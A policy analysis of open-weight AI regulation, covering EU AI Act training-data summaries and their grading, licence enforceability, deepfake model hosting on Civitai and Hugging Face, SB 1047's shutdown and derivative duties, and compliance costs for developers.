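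Other parts of the form are much vaguer, partly to protect trade secrets. For the amount of text, a developer ticks one of three boxes, and the middle box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Training the 3-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take 1.8 × 10^19 operations at the bottom of that range and 1.8 × 10^23 at the top, so the form would not show whether the model had passed the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. DeepSeek voluntarily published a figure of 33 trillion tokens for V4 Pro, though the form would only have required it to tick "more than 10 trillion". Open Future, which had proposed a stricter template, criticises the Commission in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures.

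Even from an accurate and complete summary, a novelist may not be able to tell whether a developer used her books. A developer has to name a public data set only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. For a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off would be 300 billion tokens, or about 3 million books at 100,000 tokens each. A downloadable collection of 200,000 pirated novels would be far below that, so the developer could give a general description instead of naming the collection.

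A newspaper with a large website has a better chance, since it should appear among the top domains. But the list covers only websites that the developer crawled or had others crawl for it. If the developer got the newspaper's articles from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, it can report the archive as a public data set and doesn't have to list the newspaper.

### How researchers grade the summaries

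Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and at Mozilla, which funded the work, have been collecting and grading the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives its name and, separately, whether it gives a contact address. One researcher scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and another checks the scores.

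They weight each question from 1 to 25 by importance. In a section with only two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a developer that answered only the important one would score 96%, compared with 4% for answering only the trivial one.

Each summary gets two grades. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade covers whether people can find the document, follow its links and understand it. In AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, an A+ requires at least 95%, a B+ 80%, a C 50% and a D+ 40%.

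The researchers can't see the training data, so they count a statement as "correct" unless something contradicts it, which means a developer that lied consistently could get an A.

The grades also partly reflect how easy the data is to describe. The researchers skip questions that don't apply, so Bria AI, which trains its image models only on licensed data, had little to explain and did well. They also grade the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who disclose more than they must, so a mediocre grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law.

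### From five summaries to eighty

In January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They did find four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, Bria AI and the Polish volunteer project SpeakLeash. They also graded a file that Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model, which resembled the template but didn't mention the AI Act. Where the template called for a yes or no on one kind of data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

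Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported in December 2025 that the makers of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's third series hadn't met even the Commission's reduced standard. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required.

Small projects had published summaries of their training data, while the richest companies had not. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) conclude in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that well-funded companies should certainly be able to do the same. These companies can handle the paperwork, but one like OpenAI has more to fear from copyright claims than the Swiss AI Initiative, which already publishes its training data.

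| Date | Summaries found | Models that seemed to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August count comes from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after the Commission gained the power to fine. By then Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral had all published summaries. The December figures come from *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list on the lab's website. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines influenced large companies much more than the duty to publish did.

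The rise from 5 to 80 overstates the progress, because the number of missing summaries also rose. The researchers found a summary for about 66% of the models on their two lists in August and about 63% in December, though these shares are rough because one summary can cover several models. Developers seem to have kept pace with their own new releases without reducing the share of models that lack a summary.

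The 80 summaries come from only 28 developers. Microsoft published 20 of them, including some for Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023 and don't need a summary until August 2027.

### Good grades for small projects

By early December the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. Thirteen got a B+ or better for transparency, and none of those came from a large American or Chinese company. Another 46 got a C+ or a C. The grades for usefulness were worse, with 27 summaries below a C.

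| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France, Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Large 3 | C | C |
| Meta, Muse Glimmer | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, V4 | D+ | D+ |
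| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Publishing weights made little difference to the large companies' grades. Google got the same grades for Gemma 4, which has open weights, as for Gemini 3 Pro, which doesn't. Mistral and DeepSeek both publish weights and did no better overall than OpenAI. The Index showed much the same pattern. The projects at the top have publicly available data or a public mission, and no frontier business to protect.

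The law may still have prompted DeepSeek to disclose more about its training data. In the 2025 Index, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company earned no point for explaining how it acquired its data. Its documents mentioned web pages, e-books and licensed data only in general terms. The lab found no summary from DeepSeek in August 2026 but had one by December. DeepSeek's grade was only a D+, but the company has now filled in at least part of a form about its data.

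In their August notes, the researchers explain why most large companies got a C. Developers often named Common Crawl as a source without saying which edition they had used, though its contents change between editions. Some, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain measures to filter out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. According to the lab, no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires the top domains.

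The missing lists of domains show that companies can leave out specific facts even when a rule requires them. Specific rules are still better if somebody enforces them, because an official can see at a glance that a list is missing and can demand it without inspecting any training data. The same official would struggle to decide whether a paragraph about "publicly available information" was detailed enough.

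Many of the documents were also hard to find. In its notice, the Commission tells developers to publish the summary on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. AI Accountability Lab came across several almost by accident, and found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. For an open-weight model, the obvious place is the page where people download the weights. Users are much less likely to see a summary published elsewhere.

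### The models without a summary

Of the 46 models on the lab's list of those missing a summary, 36 belong to developers that published one for some other model. Google accounts for 14. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol or gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

Some of these gaps may have an innocent explanation. The Commission lets a developer use one summary for several models if the contents would be identical, and a model built from an earlier one needs a summary only of the added data. A developer might therefore think an existing summary already covers a new model. But the notice also requires each summary to name every model it covers, so readers should be able to tell whether the new model is included.

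The other ten models come from four companies with no summary on the list: IBM, Writer, ServiceNow and the Italian company Almawave. The lab couldn't find a summary for any of four Granite 4 models from IBM, which is surprising because IBM scored 95 on the Transparency Index and earned every available point for describing its data. Writer also did well on the Index.

The Index scored an earlier Granite model, so IBM may have become more secretive since. It could also have published the facts in another format, or put the form somewhere the researchers didn't look. If IBM still describes its data as fully as it did in 2025, a copyright holder would learn more from its ordinary documents than from a C-grade summary. Counting completed forms is therefore a good way to measure compliance with Article 53, but not how much the public knows.

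Alibaba's Qwen models, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM are among the strongest and most heavily used open-weight models, but they appear on neither list. The duty also covers models offered as free downloads under open licences, so their absence doesn't mean they are exempt.

The lab gives no reason for leaving them out. It calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and Mistral's Large 4, released in November, is also on neither list, so the researchers may just be behind. That explanation is less convincing for Kimi K3, which came out in July. In an August post, the lab mentioned K3 and Alibaba while complaining that MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary. (ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since published summaries too.) Perhaps the researchers haven't settled which Chinese models count as being on the EU market, or from what date. Whatever the reason, the total of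 46 probably understates the gap among the most widely used open-weight models.

### How much of this the law caused

Nobody can compare these developers with similar ones that the AI Act doesn't cover, so the growth in summaries might have other causes. Some of it may come from better searching. The researchers had to search for the first five documents themselves, but by December they had a public website, press coverage and a standing request for people to send more.

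California's AB 2013, a separate law from the SB 53 described earlier, imposed a similar duty from 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, developers of generative AI systems offered to the public must post a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve subjects, including who owns the data, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. A company that had already collected this information for California could fill in the EU's form more cheaply.

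Still, the AI Act very probably caused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to fill in the Commission's template. They had published nothing in that format by January, and did so by the week when fines became possible. It is much less certain how much new information the law produced, because a company can fill in most of the form with things it had already disclosed. To find out, someone would have to compare each summary line by line with the developer's earlier papers and model cards, and the grades aren't based on such a comparison.

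They also don't show whether anyone acted on a summary. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a gap between disclosing information and changing what developers do or what the public understands. A summary helps a rights holder only if she can use it to make a claim, opt out or negotiate a licence, and most of the usefulness grades suggest that this would be difficult.

### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

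The summaries come from a few dozen organisations, most of them well known. To see how everyone else had responded, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face for explicit mentions of the AI Act. The search covered about 4.2 million cards for models, data sets and applications, and more than a million discussion threads. They collected repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission's power to fine took effect.

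Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched for the Act's name and abbreviations and found 2,000 cards, which two people then read and sorted. Many of the matches had nothing to do with the law. "AIA", for instance, is also the international code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. After removing the irrelevant matches and the cards that weren't in English, they had 1,394 left, or 0.033% of all cards. Among model cards, the share was about 0.05%.

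Most mentions were brief. In 1,129 of the 1,394 cards, the developer claimed to comply with the Act or stated who was responsible for complying, often in a sentence or two. Some developers passed the responsibility to whoever used the model. Few explained what they had done to comply, so readers usually cannot check the claim.

Developers claimed in nine cards that the Act didn't apply. One reasoned that its model couldn't be a general-purpose model because its training used fewer than 10^23 operations. But that number is only an indicative threshold set by the Commission and isn't in the Act.

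Users rarely monitored one another's compliance with the Act, which defenders of self-regulation hope open communities will do. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions in which someone alleged that a project was breaking the Act, and one user had started ten of them. Other people reported that user as a spammer in three threads, and project owners hid two. Four of the remaining five complaints were about licences and copyright.

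At least one developer responded to the Act by withdrawing models. The owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said in a discussion that they had retired them partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements. A transparency law can reduce the number of openly available models if developers decide that old ones aren't worth documenting.

None of this proves that developers on Hugging Face are breaking the law. Most of the 4.2 million cards describe data sets, applications, specialised models or small modifications, whose makers don't need to write a training-data summary. Summaries for many older models aren't due until 2027. A developer can also comply without naming the Act on its card, such as by putting the summary on its own website. The search would have missed Microsoft's Phi-4 file because it never mentions the Act. The study does show that someone browsing Hugging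 Face will almost never learn from a card whether the developer has complied.

### Enforcement so far

According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies during the first year. It planned to continue these discussions after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where discussions fell short.

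The AI Office used those powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information sent in late August. One concerned safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in the informal discussions. The AI Office told them to supply a summary and explain how they complied with copyright law. The requests are legally binding, and a company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

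On 11 October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It said the questions were about safety, which doesn't match Mondaq's account. The Commission hadn't named the companies, and Arab 48 noted that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. Neither account mentions a fine or a finding of non-compliance.

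The lab's two December lists also look incomplete, given the number of requests. They name only 32 developers between them, and several of those had already published a summary by early August, so some of the companies that the AI Office wrote to are probably on neither list. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could be among them, but only the Commission knows.

If the replies are inadequate, the Commission can easily act against a company that has published nothing or left out its list of domains. False answers are harder to act against, because the Commission has said that the AI Office will check whether developers have filled in the template correctly, but not whether they used particular works. A company that omitted a collection of pirated books would probably face more risk from a former employee or a lawsuit than from the regulator.

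Compliance with a disclosure rule can be poor when nobody enforces it, as American clinical trials show. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public register, normally within a year of finishing, but for years regulators fined no sponsors for failing to do so. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had met the deadline for fewer than half of due trials. In the first year of the EU's training-data summary requirement, a few willing organisations likewise published summaries while most large companies waited. The comparison is imperfect because posting a trial's results rarely exposes the sponsor to a copyright claim.

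Researchers could measure the reporting failure in clinical trials because the register shows which trials exist and when each trial's results were due. The EU has no equivalent register for AI models, so the Dublin team has to find the summaries itself and judge which are missing. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office publish all the summaries on a central website.

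## Safety after the weights are published

People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that there is no "kill switch", because the developer can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. A training-data summary, by contrast, stays accurate however many people copy the model.

Without technical control, a developer has to rely on other people to keep its model safe. It can forbid harmful uses in a licence and hope that users comply, or that communities and hosting platforms will act against those who don't. A legislature can make some of this conduct a legal duty, but it can only require what a developer or platform is able to do.

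### Why a use policy may not bind anyone

A licence permits people to do things that the owner of a work could otherwise forbid, such as copying it. Apache 2.0, the licence of 223 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, gives anyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work. It also sets out everything people must do when they pass the work on, such as keeping the copyright notices. MIT, another common licence, has even fewer requirements. Chae and colleagues conclude that these licences are incompatible with a separate policy that forbids particular uses. A developer that publishes such a policy contradicts its own licence, which will often prevail. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models have this conflict.

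A use policy might still bind people as a contract, but a contract needs both sides to agree. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless visitors had good reason to notice them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms behind a link on the bookseller's website. People who download Qwen have even less notice of Alibaba's policy, because the model cards don't link to it.

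A gated download gives people notice of the terms, since they have to accept them before they get the weights. But if one of them posts a copy elsewhere, people who download that copy haven't accepted the terms. Copyright would still bind them if it protected the weights, because it applies to anyone who copies a protected work. That protection is doubtful, though, because copyright requires a human author and a training program sets the numbers. Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely to qualify than source code, but no court has settled the question.

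Some developers, including Meta with Llama, put the use policy inside a custom licence, so the two at least don't contradict each other. Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 that also includes the policy, as an exhibit. This would help when the user is a business, because its lawyers read licences and a court can identify it.

It would do little about people who ignore licences, because a developer can't detect or stop a breach when the model runs on someone else's computer. Chae and colleagues concede that enforcement is difficult and expect use policies to work partly by setting shared expectations.

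### Licence terms that disappear

Licence terms can't set expectations if people never see them. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced what happened to licences as programmers built applications on other people's models. They searched code on GitHub, where programmers share software, for 9,112 Hugging Face models that had more than 20 likes, and used software to check that the code ran the model and didn't just mention it.

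In 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and an application, the application's licence conflicted with the model's. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with AI-specific licences, which often restrict use, kept a licence of that kind. The figure was 25.3% for copyleft licences, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms.

The 35.5% figure measures licence conflicts under a fixed set of rules, not proven breaches. The rules, applied by Jewitt and colleagues, require an application to carry the terms of the AI licence with it. In 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts, a permissive licence such as MIT replaced an AI licence. Without that group, the rate would fall to 5.3%. A compatibility table from the EU, which doesn't cover the special terms in AI licences, gives 3.2%. Many of the applications probably don't contain the weights, only a line of code that downloads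 them from Hugging Face. A court might not consider it a breach to publish that line under an MIT licence.

The study is much better evidence that users are unaware of the restrictions. Someone who finds one of these applications sees a permissive licence and has no reason to suspect that the underlying model has a list of forbidden uses. That also makes it harder to argue that they agreed to the list.

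Programmers probably drop many of the licence terms out of habit. Among GitHub projects that use closed models through a paid service, 81.5% also have permissive licences. The researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. A prompt from GitHub or Hugging Face might therefore preserve many of the terms, at least among programmers willing to comply.

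Modified models are a clearer case than applications because they build directly on the original weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined how licences change between Hugging Face models and the models derived from them. When developers changed the licence of a model based on Google's Gemma, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions on use. The paper infers that the pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

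### What a community can refuse

Communities can try to discourage misuse without a binding licence. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eleven people involved in an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. The researchers chose the project because its leaders had publicly opposed non-consensual pornography and other unethical uses. That makes it close to a best case for community norms, though the interviews are several years old and cover only one project.

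The leaders felt that the choice was no longer theirs, because their licence, the GPL, lets anyone use the code for any purpose. They discussed adding a filter against pornography, but many participants saw no point, because anyone could delete it from the code. One leader feared that a filter would drive users to an unfiltered copy run by people with no ethical rules.

Another participant thought a filter would stop many people, because most of those who want such videos aren't good programmers. Likewise, a safeguard on an AI model can reduce casual misuse even if an expert could remove it. But once one expert publishes a copy without it, everyone else can use that copy without any expertise.

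The project's leaders could still withhold their help. They refused technical support to people making pornography and banned those who asked for it. They were less strict when enforcement got in the way of their work. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports but tried not to read those details because he wanted the reports for fixing bugs.

Pressure from GitHub, which had put the project behind a login wall, made the leaders do more. The project adopted a code of conduct as a condition of having the wall removed, and one leader also worked with GitHub to delete pornographic images from old discussion threads. The leaders complained that a rival project, whose page linked directly to a pornographic website, didn't seem to have faced the same restrictions.

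Widder and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by faults in the software and harm caused by how people use it. Open code helps with faults but not with misuse, because nobody can see what a particular user does with the program.

### What the platforms remove

Refusing to help prevents misuse only while users need the help. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that by the end of 2024, someone with a home computer could adapt an image model within minutes to depict a particular person. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Of the roughly 2,000 deepfake models they studied more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

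Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual images of real people, but not models that could produce them. An uploader could comply by advertising the model with innocent pictures. Hawkins and colleagues read Hugging Face's policy as banning any content published without the consent of the people in it. Deepfake models made up about 4% of the Hugging Face models in their sample and 18% of the Civitai ones. The stricter rule may have contributed to the difference, but the comparison isn't fair because on Civitai the researchers counted only small add-on files, the format that most deepfake makers use.

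Civitai did enforce some rules well. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed for photorealistic images of children. This suggests that a platform can exclude much of the material it is determined to block.

404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai lost its credit-card processor in May 2025. That month the site banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws in the US and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Payment companies thus helped bring about a ban that the site's own norms had not produced.

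Civitai gave uploaders notice before it deleted at least 50,000 models, and users organised to save copies. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had traced more than 5,000 of them, roughly a tenth, to Hugging Face. The uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", and people found them through a separate website. The rest may have survived elsewhere, but the ban probably made them harder to find. If platforms shared digital fingerprints of banned files, Hugging Face could automatically block exact copies, but not altered ones.

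Hugging Face seems to remove models mostly after someone complains. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* says its reporters sent the company a list of models made to generate sexual images of celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of them, left others online, and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders. Its spokesperson encouraged people to report such models, but didn't answer when asked whether the company looked for them itself.

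The rules are also unclear. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people in Hugging Face's policy, which contradicts the reading by Hawkins and colleagues. One of the company's co-founders removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing and said the site's terms forbid impersonation without consent. But similar models of Joe Biden stayed up, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

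Hugging Face has far more control over Spaces, because people run these applications on the site itself. For AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), researchers prompted the models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the nine did so, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026). Only 3% of the Spaces AI Forensics audited showed any sign of moderating their output.

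The test was small, with one request sent to nine models, but the fact that open weights can't be recalled doesn't excuse the result. Hugging Face could refuse to host an image editor that has no filter, and it can shut down one that is already running. On 30 July 2026, a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to ask how the company had reviewed such tools before they became public. Legal duties on platforms would probably achieve more for hosted tools like these than for downloads, because removing a download page doesn't remove the copies people already have.

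### Which duties a developer can perform

The same difference between hosted and downloaded models determines which legal duties make sense for a developer that gives its weights away.

| Duty | Can the developer perform it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | Tests can miss abilities that people discover or add later |
| Published risk assessment | Yes | Later corrections may not reach people who already have the model |
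| Training-data summary | Yes | It covers only the developer's own training, not other people's changes |
| Incident reporting | Partly | The developer knows only about incidents that someone reports to it or makes public |
| Monitoring of use | Only on its own service | It can't see what people do with downloaded copies |
| Recall | No | It can remove its own download page and offer a safer version, but nobody has to switch |
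| Shutdown | Only for copies it runs | Other people's copies keep working |

A developer can fully perform the first three duties before anyone downloads the model. Open release therefore weakens transparency duties less than it weakens safety duties, except for testing. Testing is also most useful before release, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability a month later can warn people but can't take the ability away.

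Neither norms nor laws can change the last two rows. A regulator could fine a company for failing to recall its model, but the fine wouldn't retrieve any copies. Norms wouldn't either, since the people most likely to misuse a model are the least likely to delete it when asked.

Hedlin wants the US to develop ways to remove dangerous abilities from open-weight models, and guardrails that users can't easily strip out. These might help, but developers would have to apply both before releasing the weights. A law could encourage this by requiring developers to test how well their safeguards survive modification.

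### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause or enable catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The bill would have barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

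The bill also required a developer to be able to shut its model down completely. Critics of the early drafts feared that this meant every copy, including those on other people's computers. No developer could have met such a duty after publishing its weights, so in practice it would have banned open release of the covered models. In the final text, legislators limited the duty to training and to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled.

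The change answered much of the objection that the bill demanded the impossible, because an open-weight developer could have complied by switching off its own servers. But it also meant that the duty did not cover downloaded copies, which were the reason for worrying about open weights.

Responsibility for modified models was harder to settle. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor modified versions posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Someone who fine-tuned a model took over these duties only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for a version without them.

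The EU's one-third threshold is similar to SB 1047's 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30% of the bill's main threshold. But under the EU's rule, people who make small, dangerous changes normally have no duties, whereas SB 1047 required the original developer to plan for such changes.

Opponents argued that a company shouldn't be responsible for what strangers do to its model, and that the threat of lawsuits would make companies keep their weights private. Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety. The original developer is also the only party that can act before a dangerous model spreads. For the most dangerous models, the supporters have the better argument, because a developer that relies on a safeguard it knows people can cheaply remove isn't taking much care.

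The opponents were probably right about the effect, though. A developer can't supervise modified copies, so if a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, reasonable care would often mean not publishing the weights. The duty would mainly have limited what developers could release, even though it seems to concern other people's modifications. Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous the model is and how much good the open version would do.

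Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 on other grounds, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down or to take reasonable care over derivatives.

### Offering a service before publishing the weights

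A developer can keep control of a model at first by launching it as an online service and publishing the weights later. Until it publishes them, it can monitor use, investigate incidents and shut the model down, so it can perform every duty in the table except recalling the weights, which are not yet public. Moonshot planned a gap of up to eleven days for Kimi K3.

Communities could make such a delay a norm, or a law could require one for the most capable models. It would need to be longer than eleven days for testers to examine biological as well as cyber risks, and someone would have to decide in advance which findings would stop the release. A delay can't reveal everything, because people who plan to misuse the model can wait for the weights, and a model that behaves well on the developer's servers may behave very differently after someone modifies it. Testers would therefore need access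 to the weights during the delay.

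## Who would bear the duties and whom the law can reach

Opponents of mandates argue that the paperwork will overwhelm small projects. They also argue that an EU or California law will not reach the companies that matter most, because Chinese developers make many of the most used open-weight models.

### What the duties cost

A volunteer who fine-tunes someone else's model normally has no duties under the EU's AI Act, because small modifications fall far below the Commission's one-third threshold. The Act's preamble also says that people who develop models for non-professional or research purposes shouldn't have to comply, though a preamble isn't binding by itself.

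California's training-data law, AB 2013, is harder on volunteers. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open weights. The law covers free releases, as well as fine-tuning that materially changes what a system does or how well it works. Read literally, it requires a student who publishes a noticeably improved model to post a summary covering twelve topics on her own website.

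She could describe her own data quickly. A Hugging Face employee needed 40 minutes on average to write a detailed model card. But she can't describe the original model's training data if its developer never disclosed it. California is unlikely to pursue her, since AB 2013 has no penalties of its own and the attorney general decides whether to enforce it under the state's unfair-competition law, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. Still, a law shouldn't depend on officials ignoring most of the people it covers, and a threshold like the EU's would fix this.

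Activity on Hugging Face shows little sign that the EU's AI Act is taking up volunteers' time. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched the descriptions of more than 70 million changes to projects there and found fewer than 200 that referred to the Act, though people can comply without mentioning it. They recommend documentation templates, automated checks and clearer guidance on who the Act covers, all of which would be cheap.

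The complaint about small projects is strongest for a publicly funded laboratory, which can face a much larger bill. The Swiss AI Initiative already publishes its data, so the training-data summary took little extra work, and the summary got an A. But its largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A successor that used 60% more computing would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 and trigger the systemic-risk duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting. The consortium would probably have to hire people to meet these duties, which would apply even though it has no product to sell.

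Several forecasts give a rough idea of companies' compliance costs. In 2021 the European Commission estimated the cost of meeting the AI Act's requirements for a typical high-risk AI system costing about €170,000 to build. A study for the Commission added the cost of a quality management system, the set of internal procedures a company would need if it didn't already have one. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked several language models how long a company would need to comply with New York's RAISE bill as it then stood, including its safety protocol.

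| Task | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Detailed model card from public information | 40 minutes |
| Meeting the requirements for one high-risk system | €6,000–7,000 |
| Outside verification of that system | €3,000–7,500 |
| Quality management system | €193,000–330,000 to set up, then about €71,000 a year |
| First year under the RAISE bill | About 1,100–2,800 hours |

Only the first figure comes from someone doing the work. The EU figures concern finished systems rather than models, and a language model's estimate about a bill is weak evidence. They also leave out testing for dangerous abilities, which is probably the most expensive part of a frontier developer's duties.

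The table does show why company size matters. At an assumed $150 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $420,000. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in California and New York, but 21% for a start-up with revenue of $2 million.

### What thresholds leave out

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. This would exempt a university that trains one unusually large model. But a law that measured size by revenue could miss a well-funded company that gives its weights away and earns little, while a threshold based on research spending would cover it.

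Compute thresholds can miss capable models distilled from larger ones, as well as specialised biology models, which may be dangerous after far less training than a chatbot. California's combination of compute and revenue thresholds seems better than either alone, because only developers with high revenue must have a safety framework.

Neither measure suits copyright. A novelist has the same interest in knowing that a developer used her books, whether its model is large or small. The EU's approach makes sense here, because it requires nearly every developer of general-purpose models to provide a summary of its training data but lets small companies list fewer websites.

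### Withdrawals and exclusions

A developer can also avoid a duty by withdrawing its model. Stability AI linked its removal of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 to the AI Act's coming requirements, but it had other reasons. The models dated from late 2022, and the company had since released better ones. It had trained versions 2.0 and 2.1 on data from LAION, the collection in which a researcher found child sexual abuse material, and it was fighting copyright claims over its image models.

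The Act's demands on such old models are also modest. Their summaries aren't due until August 2027, and the Commission lets developers leave gaps if they explain why they can't recover the information. It isn't even clear that these models count as general-purpose. The model card for Stable Diffusion 2 gives 200,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 processors, each of which can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. If they ran at 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption, the total is:

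200,000 × 3,600 × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10^22 operations

That is just below the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23. Stability may therefore have withdrawn the models partly because of duties it didn't have. Clearer guidance might have kept them available, though a company with little to gain from an old model might have removed it anyway.

Meta's exclusion of European users is a better-known case, but weaker evidence against transparency duties. Its September 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta did the same with Llama 4 in April 2025. Europeans could still use products that other companies built on these models and download the text-only versions of Llama 3.2.

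Privacy law is a more likely reason than the AI Act for Meta's decision to exclude only the multimodal models, because the Act's documentation duties don't distinguish between text and images. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, and a month later Meta blamed Europe's "unpredictable" regulation for withholding the models. Meta was also lobbying for looser rules, and may have wanted to show Europeans what they would lose under strict ones.

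Llama 3.2 was also not open enough to test how a law treats open-source projects. Lawfare points out that the model's licence terms change when someone builds it into a product, which conflicts with the standard definition of open-source software.

A regional exclusion can also move the duties onto a business less able to perform them. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU, including inside other companies' products, a business that builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the model's provider. That business would then have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen.

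### Binding a developer abroad

The Commission can't easily collect a fine from a foreign developer with no money or staff in the EU. Once other people have copied the weights to their own sites, the Commission can't keep the model out of Europe either.

Regulators can best put pressure on a company through its other business. Alibaba and Tencent sell cloud services in Europe, so a fine or a restriction could hurt them even if they give their weights away. A laboratory that only publishes weights has much less to lose.

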